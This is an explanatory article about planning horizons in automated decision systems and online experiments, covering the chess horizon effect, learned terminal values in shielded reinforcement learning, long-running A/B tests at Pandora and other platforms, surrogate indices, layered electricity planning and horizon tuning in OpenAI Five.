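A system with a short horizon can detect a problem too late to prevent it. Suppose a machine will break down in ten days at a cost of 20. Preventing the breakdown costs 5 but takes nine days, and the planner looks seven days ahead. By the time the breakdown falls within the planner's horizon, only seven days remain, which is too few to prevent it.

| Day | Days until the breakdown | In the seven-day plan? | Can prevention finish in time? |
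|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | No | Yes |
| 1 | 9 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 8 | No | No |
| 3 | 7 | Yes | No |

The planner makes a new plan every day, and each plan is the best one for the seven days it covers. It still loses 20 to a breakdown it could have spent 5 to prevent, because the breakdown first appears in a plan two days after the last chance to prevent it.

The horizon must therefore exceed the remedy's *lead time*, which is how long before the harm someone has to start the remedy. It should also add the time between planning rounds. If planning happens once a week, a problem just beyond the horizon in one round is a week closer in the next, so a remedy with a nine-day lead time needs a 16-day horizon.

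The same rule applies over seconds. A car traveling at 20 meters per second that can brake at 5 meters per second squared needs 40 meters to stop, so it must start braking at least two seconds before it would reach an obstacle at that speed. A planner that looks only 1.5 seconds ahead will brake too late and hit the obstacle, however often it replans.

Discounting without a cut-off still gives the breakdown some weight, whereas a seven-day cut-off excludes it. On day 1 the breakdown is nine days away, so prevention is worthwhile if 20γ⁹ is more than 5. This requires a γ above 0.857, which is an effective horizon of just seven days.

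A terminal value can also make the planner account for a breakdown beyond its horizon. Suppose the seven-day planner gives a worn machine with no repair under way a terminal value more than 5 below that of a machine under repair. It will then choose prevention on day 0 or 1, before the breakdown falls within its horizon. The true difference is 20, so a rough estimate is enough. But the planner's description of the machine must include its wear, and whoever made the estimate must have known that wear leads to breakdowns.

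### The horizon effect

In the breakdown example, the planner missed a loss. A game-playing program can do worse by detecting a loss and making a sacrifice that only delays it beyond the program's horizon.

ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* gives an example from the doctoral thesis of Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former correspondence chess world champion. Black's pawns are certain to capture a white bishop. A human player sees this immediately, but an early chess program looked only about three half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn).

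Suppose the capture would come on the second half-move, and the program finds a pawn sacrifice that Black has to answer. The sacrifice and the reply take up two half-moves, so the capture moves to the fourth. The search stops at the third and counts the loss of a pawn, worth 1, instead of a bishop, worth 3. If the program makes the same mistake on its next turn, it loses a second pawn and still loses the bishop, for a total of 5.

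Berliner's *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973) called this the *horizon effect*. It attributed the effect to the interaction between the rule for ending the search and the *static evaluation*, the program's estimate of a position made without looking further ahead. That estimate is a terminal value. Here the program counts the bishop as safe because the bishop is still on the board.

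The usual remedy is *quiescence search*. When the program reaches its normal depth, it keeps searching any captures that are still possible and applies the static evaluation only once the position is quiet. For example, if a queen takes a defended pawn on the last half-move, a fixed-depth search counts a gain of 1, while quiescence search includes the recapture and counts a net loss of 8 (a queen is worth 9).

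Programs usually restrict this extra search to captures and similar forcing moves so that it ends. In games where most positions are unstable, such as Go, it can still take a large part of the computing time. Many chess programs also search further when a king is in check.

These methods reduce the horizon effect but do not remove it, because an extended search still has a horizon, and a long enough series of delaying moves can push an inevitable loss beyond it. The Chess Programming Wiki quotes the computer scientist Tony Marsland, who in 1992 still described such delaying moves as an unresolved defect of chess programs.

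Outside games, too, a plan should end where its terminal value is reliable, which may make some plans longer than others. For example, a battery plan can end when the battery is nearly empty.

### A learned terminal value

An engineer can write a terminal value by hand or take it from a longer, coarser plan, as power companies do. A system can also learn one from experience. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) combined a learned terminal value with short plans for simulated robots.

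In their method, a neural network proposes each action. A safety check, or *shield*, simulates the action and then tests whether a backup rule, such as braking to a halt, could still keep the robot safe. If it couldn't, the shield rejects the action. Earlier versions then applied the backup rule, which was safe but often left the robot stuck. Banerjee and colleagues instead search for a safe sequence of actions with the highest value of

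r(0) + γ·r(1) + … + γ^(n−1)·r(n−1) + γ^n·Q(s(n), a(n))

where n is the planning horizon and Q is the network's estimate of the total future reward from the last state and action in the plan. In one illustration, two paths around an obstacle look equally good within the horizon, but one leads to a puddle further on. The planner picks the dry path because Q is higher there.

In the hardest test, the robot had to reach a goal inside two circular walls, each with a small rotating opening. With a five-step horizon, it earned an average reward of 13.0 per run, compared with −0.9 for the earlier method. The shield intervened 24 times per run, down from 240.

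Banerjee and colleagues repeated this test with horizons of one, five and nine steps. The five-step planner earned far more reward than the one-step planner and triggered the shield much less often. The nine-step planner learned faster than the five-step planner, but both ended at the same level. In this task, extra planning depth mainly helped while the learned estimate was still poor. The search effort needed to explore the full depth also rose roughly exponentially between two and nine steps.

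The result comes from one simulated task with a perfect model and no randomness, so the figure of five steps doesn't carry over to other systems. It also shows that a learned terminal value can't always replace planning, since the one-step planner also used a learned terminal value. This is probably because a robot that rarely gets through the openings collects little experience of what lies beyond them, so its estimate stays poor.

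### How errors in the estimate affect decisions

Banerjee and colleagues prove that choosing an action from such a plan loses at most

2Bγ^n + ε

compared with the best action, where B is the largest error in Q among the states that the planner can reach in n steps, and ε is the loss from an incomplete search. The factor of 2 arises because the planner can overrate the ending it picks by B and underrate the best ending by B.

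If B is 10 and γ is 0.99, the first term is 19.8 for a one-step plan and 18.3 for a nine-step plan. Planning a few steps further therefore reduces the guaranteed limit only slightly, while halving the error in Q halves it. The experiment's large gap between one-step and five-step plans must have come mostly from something other than the factor γ^n.

The planner picks the ending with the highest estimated value, so the estimate it relies on can also be less accurate than the average estimate. Suppose ten endings are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 1.5 too high on average. With 1,000 endings, it will be about 3.2 too high. A more thorough search makes this problem worse, even if the model that predicts the next state is accurate.

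Early in training, the robots had trouble reaching the goal because their estimate, Q, was still inaccurate. One got past the obstacles but then couldn't reliably reach the goal at the center. Another spent a long time trying to cross the second wall, retreated and got stuck before it got through. The plans were safe throughout because the shield checked safety without relying on Q.

A terminal value lets a system plan for seconds or days and still account for the months that follow, but the system then relies on that value to estimate what happens in those months. If the estimate gives no weight to a kidney injury eight months away, the plan won't either. Replanning can't correct this because every new plan uses the same estimate, so someone has to compare the estimate with what happens after the plan ends.

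## Measuring consequences that arrive months later

An operator can check an estimate of the next year only against records covering that year, and most systems keep much shorter records. Suppose a notification system learns from logs that follow each message for seven days. If a message brings three visits that week and the user turns off notifications in week five, the log records only the three visits. An engineer could raise the discount factor γ until the effective horizon is a year, but the system would still have no data linking the message to the user turning off notifications.

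Measuring the effect of a message over a year also takes a year, by which time the app and its users may have changed. Companies therefore usually decide from a short *A/B test*, which randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the groups. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) gathered the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They report that typical tests last between three days and three months, although the platforms usually track their long-term goals by the quarter or the year.

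### Why early and late results differ

An effect can shrink, grow or change direction after a test ends, for several reasons:

- People try a feature because it is new. A test of badges at Pinterest raised the number of daily users by 7% at first, but the gain later fell to 2.5%.
- Habits change slowly. A listener who hears more advertisements may take months to switch to another service.
- People learn what to expect. Someone who keeps seeing poor ads on a search page may stop looking at the ads there.
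- People leave, and an average over the remaining users no longer includes them.

The number of daily users responds especially slowly. The experts said that a change in how a social media platform ranks content takes about a month to produce half of its final effect on daily users. If the effect starts at zero and half of the remainder arrives each month, a one-week test captures 15% of the final effect, a two-week test 28% and a nine-week test 77%.

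A service can even lose users after a test in which every measure improved. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) describes a simple model in which new users arrive at a constant rate. Half belong to a group that gets good recommendations, with a quality of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and half to a group that gets poor ones, at 0.25. Better recommendations make people stay longer, so the first group makes up three-quarters of the users at any time. A new algorithm then lowers quality to 0.70 for the first group and raises it to 0.44 for the second.

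In a short test, average quality rises from 0.625 to 0.637, and the share of users who leave in each period falls from 14.1% to 13.6%. But by the time the group sizes settle, the first group has shrunk by 16% and the second has grown by a third. Because the first group was three times as large, the service ends up with 3.5% fewer users, and average quality falls to 0.611. The model shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

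### Twenty-one months of advertising on Pandora

Pandora, an internet radio service, ran an unusually long experiment on how listeners respond to advertising. From June 2014 to April 2016, it randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to different amounts of advertising and kept each assignment fixed throughout. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

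Nine groups had three, four or six breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break, so the planned range was 3 to 12 ads an hour. The actual range was only 2.7 to 5.0, partly because Pandora didn't always have an ad to play and partly because the experiment covered only its mobile app. A control group, which kept the existing schedule, heard 3.6 ads an hour.

In the final month, the group with the most ads listened for 2.9% fewer hours than the control group, and the group with the fewest listened for 1.8% more. Across all the groups, each additional ad per hour reduced listening by about 2.1%. The effect was much smaller at the start:

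| Effect of 1% more advertising | First month | End of the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Hours listened | −0.02% | −0.070% |
| Days active | −0.025% | −0.076% |

The differences between groups kept growing for a year and mostly stabilized after 12 to 15 months, so a test lasting a month or two could have underestimated the long-run effect by a factor of three.

An underestimate this large can reverse a decision even though the sign of the effect stays the same. At the first-month rate, an extra ad per hour would reduce listening by about 0.6%, compared with 2.1% in the end. An operator willing to lose 1% of listening for the revenue from that ad would add it based on the early result but not the final one.

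The sources of the lost listening also explain why a short test misses so much of it. Only about 18% of the decline came from shorter listening on the days when people used Pandora. Another 42% came from active listeners using it on fewer days, and 40% from people who didn't listen at all in the final month. A test that measured only listening time per day of use would have missed most of the effect, however long it ran.

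Some listeners responded to the ads by subscribing to the ad-free version for $4.99 a month. Each additional ad per hour raised the share of subscribers by 0.14 percentage points and the share who had stopped listening by 0.34 points.

Subscriptions and listening also change at different speeds. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users over 18 months. The effect on subscriptions settled in less than six months, but the effect on listening took more than a year. If Pandora judged a new ad schedule after six months, it would count the full gain in subscriptions but only part of the loss in listening. It therefore needs a separate time horizon for each outcome.

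Past records were a poor substitute for the experiment. Goli and colleagues followed listeners in the control group over 20 months and compared changes in the ads they heard with changes in their listening. This comparison overestimated the effect of ads on listening time by a factor of about three. A likely reason is that many advertisers limit how often one person can hear the same ad, so people who listen for many hours run out of ads. Listening longer then reduces the number of ads they hear per hour, but in the records it looks as if hearing fewer ads made them listen longer.

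### When the direction changes

A late result can also have the opposite sign from the early one. Sigerson and colleagues list several cases:

| Change | Early result | Late result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the comparison group |
| Facebook ranked posts with fewer checks on quality, such as those against clickbait | After one month, most measures of activity were higher, with about 0.4% more posts and other items shown | After two years, activity was lower |
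| YouTube gave "trashy" or tabloid-style videos a lower rank | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher than in the comparison group |

All three cases involve the quality of what people receive. A misleading headline gets a click today, but users who see many of them may gradually stop coming back. Microsoft saw a similar pattern when it deliberately made Bing's search results worse. People put more effort into refining their searches, which could look like greater use, but they gradually lost confidence and returned less often.

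Most of the experts thought such reversals were rare, and they agreed that the published literature probably overstates them because they are interesting. In 2012, researchers at Microsoft reported that they couldn't find an experiment in which a statistically significant result (one that chance is unlikely to explain) had become significant in the opposite direction. The experts named three exceptions: changes to content quality, games that push hard for revenue and drive players away, and some pricing experiments.

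However, the evidence that reversals are rare is limited. Companies seldom run long experiments, and a test that stops after two weeks can't detect a reversal that takes two years to appear. Companies also usually stop ordinary tests early if the first results are very good or very bad, so the tests that continue are not a representative sample.

### Separating what users have learned

Even a long experiment may not reveal whether people have changed. Suppose version B of a search page shows more ads than version A, and after three months users of B click on more ads in total. They may have become less interested in each ad and click more only because there are more ads. Seasonal changes and updates to the ad system can also alter the difference between A and B from week to week, and these changes may be larger than the effect of a gradual change in interest.

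Google's search-advertising team solved this problem with a *post-period*, a time after the experiment when both groups see version A (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*). If the group that had version B now clicks on 3% fewer ads, the difference must come from what users learned during the previous months, because both groups are seeing the same pages. The team also compares the groups before the experiment, again with identical pages, to check that they started out alike.

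A post-period can measure learning only after the experiment ends. To follow learning as it happens, the team added a second group that sees version B for only one day. Each day, the team picks new members for this group from people who normally see version A. On any day, the long-term group and the one-day group both see version B and differ only in how long they have seen it.

In ten such experiments, users' willingness to click approached a new level roughly exponentially, with large changes at first and smaller ones later. The results led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. They add that a short A/B test might have supported showing more ads.

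A company can also make use of people joining a test on different days. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, divide users into *cohorts* by the day they joined. The company can then compare users who have had five days of exposure with users on their first day, and a two-week test provides many such pairs of cohorts. The method combines all these comparisons, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In simulations, its margin of error was half that of Google's design with one-day groups.

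Simionato and colleagues also separate the behavior of active users from the number of users who remain. They simulated a streaming service that adds ads between videos:

- In the first week, the ads produced an average gain of 0.32 in clicks.
- The estimated long-term gain among active users was only 0.02.
- The estimated change in clicks over a user's whole remaining time with the service was −0.70, because more users left.

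Someone who looked only at active users would conclude that the ads do no lasting harm.

The method extends a two-week record into the distant future by assuming that effects follow an exponential curve. The simulated effects were designed to follow such a curve, so the test doesn't show that effects on real users do. At Pandora, where listening took over a year to settle, the first two weeks of data would give little indication of the final level.

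### Predicting the late result

An operator who can't wait can use a *surrogate outcome*, an early measurement that predicts a later result. The most common method, the *surrogate index*, combines several early measurements into one prediction. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang introduced it in a 2019 working paper. It has three steps:

1. Use past data to calculate the average late result for people with each pattern of early results.
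2. Run a short experiment and record everyone's early results.
3. Predict each person's late result from the past data and compare the averages of the two groups.

For example, suppose an app's developers want to know how a new version affects the share of users who are still active after a year. They have two weeks of results from an experiment on the new version and a year of data on earlier users.

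| Visits in the first two weeks | Still active after a year (past data) | Share of users, old version | Share of users, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| 3–6 | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 7 or more | 80% | 20% | 30% |

The predicted share for the old version is 0.4 × 20% + 0.4 × 50% + 0.2 × 80%, or 44%. For the new version it is 50%, so the index predicts a gain of six percentage points.

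*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind such a prediction:

- Nothing other than chance determines who gets which version, once the analysis accounts for what the company knew about the users beforehand. Random assignment ensures this.
- *Surrogacy* means that, among people with the same early results and the same background, knowing which version someone had gives no further information about the late result.
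- *Comparability* means that the link between early and late results is the same in the past data as in the experiment.

Surrogacy would fail if the new version got its extra visits by sending more notifications. People who visit because an app prompts them may be less attached to it than people who visit unprompted. Suppose that, with the new version, the shares still active after a year are really 15%, 40% and 65%. The total is then 40%, a loss of four percentage points, whereas the index predicted a gain of six.

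Comparability would fail if a competitor had entered the market since the company collected its past data. If the shares are now 10%, 30% and 50% for both versions, the real gain is four percentage points, from 26% to 30%. The index still ranks the versions correctly here, but it overstates the benefit.

A related danger is the *surrogate paradox*, in which a change improves the early measure but harms the late one. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a subscription service whose loyal users respond differently from those close to canceling. Suppose 900 loyal subscribers watch an extra hour a week and 100 who are close to canceling watch half an hour less. Average viewing rises by 0.85 hours a week. But the loyal subscribers would have stayed anyway, so if some of the others cancel, the service loses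 subscribers. Analyzing the two groups separately would reveal the problem, but a company often can't tell who is close to canceling.

A good surrogate index can still be far more useful than the raw early result. *Targeting for Long-Term Outcomes* (2020) tested one against 18 months of revenue. After the first month, the index's estimates of the average effect were indistinguishable from those based on the real 18-month figures. By contrast, choosing whom to target by revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the comparison of targeting by the index with targeting by the true outcome had little statistical power, so it could have missed a real difference.

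Another approach is to look for a better early measurement. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked users of a social media platform whether they intended to come back for similar content. The answers were better than clicks, likes or other survey questions at predicting whether people returned the next day. The team trained a model to predict the answers and used it to adjust the ranking of content. In a 14-day test, engagement, retention and content quality improved. These results cover at most two weeks, so whether the gains last for months remains an open question.

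### Changes that stay in place

The surrogate index suits a treatment that ends, such as a training course or a single discount, but a new ranking algorithm continues to affect people after the test. Suppose it makes people visit 1% less often with each week of exposure. Visits are down 2% after two weeks and 23% after half a year. An ordinary surrogate index starts from the 2% and predicts what would happen if the algorithm were then switched off.

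*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* handles this with *longitudinal surrogates*, measurements that the company repeats throughout the test. It uses them to estimate how a user's present activity and continued use of the new version affect activity in the next period. It then applies that estimate repeatedly to project activity in later periods, much as a planner uses a model to simulate one step after another.

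The method requires each period's measurements to capture every way that earlier exposure affects later outcomes. If people are growing tired of a feature but still use it as often as before, measuring use alone won't reveal the coming decline. In two experiments on the messaging platform WeChat, each with over a million users, the method reduced bias by an average of 59.8% compared with two simpler forecasts, one that assumed the effect would stay constant and one from a standard time-series model.

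A company that has completed many experiments can use them to predict the late effect of a new one, without predicting the behavior of individual users. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, base this prediction on the late effects of past experiments that began in a similar way. If effects typically halved in those experiments, an early gain of 4% suggests a late gain of about 2%.

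Hartog and colleagues examined 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, using the first 20 days to predict the effect on day 55. The average level of an outcome often fluctuated while the difference between the treatment and control groups stayed fairly steady. Under surrogacy, the level and the difference should follow the same trend, so the researchers take this as evidence that the assumption fails. Their method doesn't assume surrogacy, but it does need a large collection of long experiments, including some that resemble the new one, and few companies have such a collection.

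Across many past experiments, chance differences between groups make early and late effects appear linked. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic users than the other, its results will look better both early and late, even if the new version has no effect. One remedy is to split the users of each experiment at random into two halves, then take the early effect from one half and the late effect from the other. The same chance difference is unlikely to appear in both halves.

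A short-term measure can also stop predicting a long-term outcome once a company starts trying to raise the short-term measure. Sigerson and colleagues report an expert's example in which past experiments linked activity on day 7 to activity on day 60. A team could raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, without making anyone more likely to be active on day 60.

### Waiting or deciding early

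Netflix has published one of the largest comparisons of early and late decisions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used the first 14 days of each test to predict the average daily outcome over 63 days. Conclusions based on these predictions agreed with those based on the full 63 days about 95% of the time.

That figure overstates how good the early measure is. About 79% of the 63-day comparisons showed no significant effect, so a rule that always predicted "no effect" would have agreed 79% of the time. The two measures also partly overlap, because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days. The early measure did less well at choosing which changes to launch. It selected 65% of the changes that the 63-day result would have supported, and 79% of the changes it selected were supported by the later result. None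 of the changes it selected turned out to be significantly harmful.

Missing a third of the good changes may be acceptable, because shorter tests let a company run more of them. It would need about 54% more tests to find the same number of good changes (1/0.65 ≈ 1.54), and shortening tests from two months to two weeks allows up to four times as many. Zhang and colleagues conclude that faster testing probably wins if extra tests cost little and the additional ideas are as good as the existing ones. But they judged the early results against only two months of data, and at Pandora even a two-month result could have been a third of the final effect.

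One error of this kind may do little harm, but a company that makes thousands of decisions with the same measure could repeat it thousands of times. Ting and Hung (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Long-Term Experimentation*, modeled a company that repeatedly tests whether to move a setting one step up or down and launches each change that looks significantly better. With an accurate but noisy measure, the company makes some wrong moves, so the setting wanders around the best value. With a biased measure, it wanders around the wrong value. In the long run, the average loss is

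k · (m² + v/g)

where m is the distance between the value that the biased measure favors and the truly best one, v is the variance of the setting under the accurate measure, g is the factor by which the biased measure improves the ratio of signal to noise, and k is how quickly results worsen away from the best value. The table uses k = 1 and v = 100.

| Measure | Loss from bias | Loss from noise | Total |
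|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but noisy | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Early measure with twice the signal-to-noise ratio, best value 5 steps off | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Early measure with twice the signal-to-noise ratio, best value 10 steps off | 100 | 50 | 150 |

A biased early measure can therefore be the better choice, even over many decisions. But doubling the bias quadruples its share of the loss, while doubling the noise only doubles the noise's share. In the last row, no improvement in precision would make the early measure the better choice, because the bias alone causes a loss of 100. Ting and Hung suggest that companies with well-optimized products should worry more about bias than about noise.

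Their model also covers an early measure that makes every effect look smaller without changing which value looks best. That bias is harmless, and the measure is an improvement if it reduces noise by more than it reduces the effects. This conclusion doesn't apply to Pandora's advertising decisions, even though its early results had the right sign and were too small. Pandora has to weigh lost listening against ad revenue, and underestimating only one of them changes which value looks best.

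During a year-long test, users go without an improvement or put up with a harmful change, and engineers have to maintain two versions. The test also needs enough people to distinguish the effect from chance. Each of Pandora's nine groups had about 1.8 million listeners, and chance typically shifted a group's average listening time by about 0.23%. With 18,000 listeners per group, chance would typically shift it by about 2.3%, which is more than the effect of one extra ad per hour, so a small service could run the test for a year and still not know the answer.

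A company can launch a change on early evidence and keep a small random *holdout group* on the old version for a year. Most users get the change immediately, and the company can reverse it if the late result is bad. This works only for harm that can be undone, and the company loses the comparison if it gives everyone the new version. *Post Launch Evaluation of Policies in a High-Dimensional Setting* (2025) examined using data collected before the launch to predict how users would have behaved without the change, instead of keeping a holdout group. The predictions became more biased as the data aged, and in a check where both groups had the same version, the method found an effect that didn't exist.

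Holdout groups also provide the data needed to check a surrogate. Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement that even a few long experiments are valuable for this. The most informative experiments would test kinds of changes whose effects are known to reverse or grow slowly, such as changes to advertising, notifications and content quality. A surrogate that works for ranking changes may fail for notifications, so a company can't assume that one successful check covers both.

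### Use is not the same as welfare

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies studying their own products, often with employees among the authors. The companies decide which experiments to run and which results to publish. Pandora let Goli and colleagues present their scientific results on the condition that they didn't discuss the policy implications for the company.

The outcomes measured are mostly visits, viewing time, subscriptions and revenue. People may use a service more because it is better for them, or out of habit. *Top Economists Study What Happens When You Stop Using Facebook* summarizes an experiment in which people deactivated their Facebook accounts. This freed an average of 60 minutes a day, and participants reported small but significant improvements in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety. Measured by time spent on the service, the same change would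 count as a loss.

The second Pandora experiment shows that profit and welfare can also move in opposite directions. Its researchers calculated that redistributing ads among users could raise subscription profit by 7% without reducing advertising profit. They estimated that this would lower consumer welfare by 2% on average, with a larger loss for people willing to pay more. An 18-month horizon made the profit forecast more reliable, but the researchers detected the harm to listeners only because they estimated welfare separately.

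## How horizons are set in working systems

Pandora waited 21 months for its answer. Most designers settle for a shorter horizon. Depending on the application, the limit may be computing time, how far ahead a forecast extends, or how soon an outcome is recorded.

### From seconds to a year

An automated car needs a horizon of seconds. The lead time for braking is 2 seconds at 20 meters per second, 3 seconds at 30 meters per second, and 6 seconds at 30 meters per second if a wet road halves the braking. A planner therefore has to look further ahead at high speed and in rain. Looking much further than that adds little, because the movements of other drivers are hard to predict more than a few seconds ahead.

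Controllers for batteries and heating systems usually plan a day or two ahead. Electricity prices and outdoor temperatures follow a daily cycle, and day-ahead markets publish prices only to the end of the next day. The longer plans that Prat and colleagues found necessary for some storage systems would have to rely on forecasts.

In intensive care, the planning horizon can be much shorter than the evaluation horizon. Research systems that recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, typically choose doses every four hours. Designers often judge these systems by 90-day survival, but the treatment records cover only a few days, so they attach the reward for survival to the last recorded step. If the record covers 72 hours, or 18 steps, and the discount factor γ is 0.99, survival has a weight of 0.83 at the first decision. If the program counted all 540 four-hour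 steps in 90 days, the weight would be 0.004. The shortcut keeps the weight on survival high, but the system can't plan for anything doctors do after the third day.

A lender's credit score usually predicts whether a borrower will default within about a year. Banking regulators also use a one-year probability of default when they set how much capital a bank must hold. The window limits how recent the training data can be, since a model built today can learn only from loans that are at least a year old. It also excludes later defaults, so a borrower who stops paying in month 14 of a five-year loan counts as a good customer.

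| System | Step | Horizon | What mainly limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winfield and colleagues' robot | 0.5 seconds | 10 seconds | Computing time |
| Car approaching an obstacle | A fraction of a second | Several seconds | Braking time, other drivers |
| Battery trading | 1 hour | About 48 hours | Known prices |
| Sepsis treatment | 4 hours | Days of treatment, survival at 90 days | Length of the records |
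| Credit scoring | One decision per application | About 12 months | Regulation, age of the data |

### Layers in an electricity system

An electricity system needs decisions on every one of these time scales. A single plan for a year in one-second steps would have 31.6 million steps, so operators divide the work into layers:

- Seasonal planning covers a year or more, often in weekly steps, and determines how much water to keep in reservoirs.
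- Day-ahead commitment decides which power plants will run tomorrow, because a large plant can take hours to start.
- Dispatch sets the output of the running plants every few minutes at the lowest cost.
- Fast control corrects the output within seconds when the grid's frequency drifts. It reacts to measurements and plans nothing.

With 52 weekly steps, 24 hourly steps and an hour of five-minute steps, the three planning layers have only 88 steps between them.

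Each layer gives the one below it a price or a limit that represents the period beyond the lower layer's horizon. Suppose the seasonal plan shows that water saved today could replace gas power worth €70 per MWh in February. That figure, the *water value*, becomes the terminal value in the day-ahead plan. If tomorrow's highest price is €60, the plan keeps the water. Without the water value, it would release as much as the turbines could use. If heavy rain then fills the reservoir, any more water would spill over the dam, so the water value drops toward zero and the day-ahead plan releases water.

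The day-ahead layer gives dispatch a list of running plants, and dispatch can use only those plants. Dispatch then gives fast control a target for each plant, along with a reserve of spare capacity.

Putting a price on stored water is more flexible than limiting its release. If the seasonal plan capped releases at 500 MWh a week, the operator couldn't use extra water when a breakdown elsewhere raised the electricity price to €300. With a water value of €70 instead of a cap, the day-ahead plan would include the extra release at once. But if the water value is too low, every daily plan will release too much, and a minimum reservoir level limits the damage until someone corrects the water value.

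### Tuning the horizon

The most direct way to set a horizon is to train a system at several values of γ and keep the value that does best over the evaluation horizon. Samiei and colleagues did this for three tasks in a small simulated grid, scoring each system by its total undiscounted reward. They averaged the results of five runs that differed only in their random seed.

| Task | What the system must do | Step limit | Best effective horizon |
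|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | Collect 40 rewards of 1 | 5,000 | 16 to 32 steps |
| Goal reaching | Reach a goal worth 40 and avoid 40 lava cells that cost 0.1 each | 2,500 | 32 to 512 steps |
| Four Rooms | Collect a jackpot of 36 before it disappears at step 2,116, and eight rewards of 0.5 | 6,250 | 128 steps |

In Four Rooms, horizons of 32 to 128 steps were also competitive. Setting γ = 1 was not best in any task, even though the score was undiscounted. As in the random problems of Jiang and colleagues, the best planning horizon was much shorter than the evaluation horizon.

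The best effective horizon also depended on the layout of the foraging rewards. It was about 16 steps when the rewards lay in two tight clusters and about 32 when they were scattered more widely. Reducing the number of rewards per cluster from 20 to 2 also favored longer horizons. In both cases, the system probably had to travel further between rewards, so it needed to give more weight to distant ones.

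Tuning γ by trying ten values with five runs each takes 50 training runs for one task, and the result may not suit the next task. Tuning also requires an evaluation period that the engineer can repeat many times, which is easy in a simulated grid but not with a year of loan repayments.

### Lengthening the horizon during training

Like Khetarpal and colleagues, OpenAI (2018) extended the horizon as its system, OpenAI Five, gained experience. During one training run, the team raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthened the half-life from 46 seconds to about five minutes and the effective horizon from 67 seconds to 7.4 minutes. For comparison, the longest half-life in the paper that introduced PPO, the learning algorithm OpenAI Five used, was half a second.

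Many researchers, including OpenAI's own, had expected such long horizons to require new kinds of algorithms, such as hierarchical learning, in which one part of a system sets goals for another. OpenAI Five instead used a much larger version of an existing method. According to OpenAI, the system learned to give up gold early in the game in exchange for control of the map, which the team took as a sign that it was optimizing over a long period.

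A later experiment in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested the horizon more directly. The team took a skilled version trained with a 180-second horizon and continued training it with several longer ones. The win rate rose with each longer horizon, up to the longest tested (6 to 12 minutes), but by less each time. The team started with a skilled version because they didn't expect one still learning the basics to plan far ahead.

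OpenAI Five's training data came in pieces far shorter than these horizons. The final system sent experience to the learning program every 256 steps, or about 34 seconds of play. When the program adjusted the network's memory, it traced errors back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds, according to *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*. The system could still learn from rewards many minutes away because it also learned to estimate the reward still to come after each piece ended. As that estimate improved, information about late rewards reached earlier and earlier moments.

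The reward also made the problem easier by giving OpenAI Five points for kills, gold and other signs of progress, so it didn't have to link every action to a win 40 minutes later. When the team trained a simpler one-against-one version with a reward based only on winning or losing, training was about ten times slower and leveled off at a lower skill. OpenAI Five also followed fixed scripts for buying items.

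Strong play didn't require a long final horizon either. The team later trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch and stopped before its horizon reached OpenAI Five's final setting. Rerun still won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. It had other advantages, including a settled version of the game and network from the start, so its win rate doesn't show that the shorter horizon was better.

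### Learning several horizons at once

A system can also learn with several discount factors in parallel and combine the results. The method of Samiei and colleagues keeps a separate table of action values for each discount factor γ. A small *gating network* assigns each table a weight based on the system's position and direction, with the weights adding up to 1. The system compares actions by the weighted average of their values. If the table for γ = 0.992 gets all the weight, the effective horizon is 128 steps, and it can be different in another part of the grid.

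The gate learns by reducing the error in the combined prediction of total undiscounted reward. Samiei and colleagues tested it on the three grid tasks in sequence, with 4,000 episodes (complete attempts) per task, and repeated the experiment for ten runs. Every run ended with a return between 36 and 40, close to the returns from the best fixed discount factors. In Four Rooms, the system learned to collect the jackpot in all ten runs, even in some cases where a system with a single fixed discount factor couldn't.

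The gate was less reliable at finding the right horizon. In the goal-reaching task, two of the ten runs put most of their weight on discount factors outside the effective range. In Four Rooms, four of the ten runs chose effective horizons of 32 to 128 steps, five favored worse ones, and the paper doesn't account for the tenth. Many runs also failed to collect all the small rewards. A total score of 36 to 40 can hide this because the jackpot alone is worth 36.

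Samiei and colleagues suggest that chance in training explains some of these failures and that the episodes may have been too short to collect everything after the jackpot. The way the gate learns may also contribute, because weights that predict total reward accurately don't necessarily rank the actions correctly.

The researchers reset the learning rate and the amount of random exploration whenever the task changed, so the system didn't have to detect changes by itself. They also chose a different starting learning rate for each task, which means engineers still had settings to tune. All the tests used a small grid where the system could store a value for every situation, and it is still unknown whether gating works with large neural networks.

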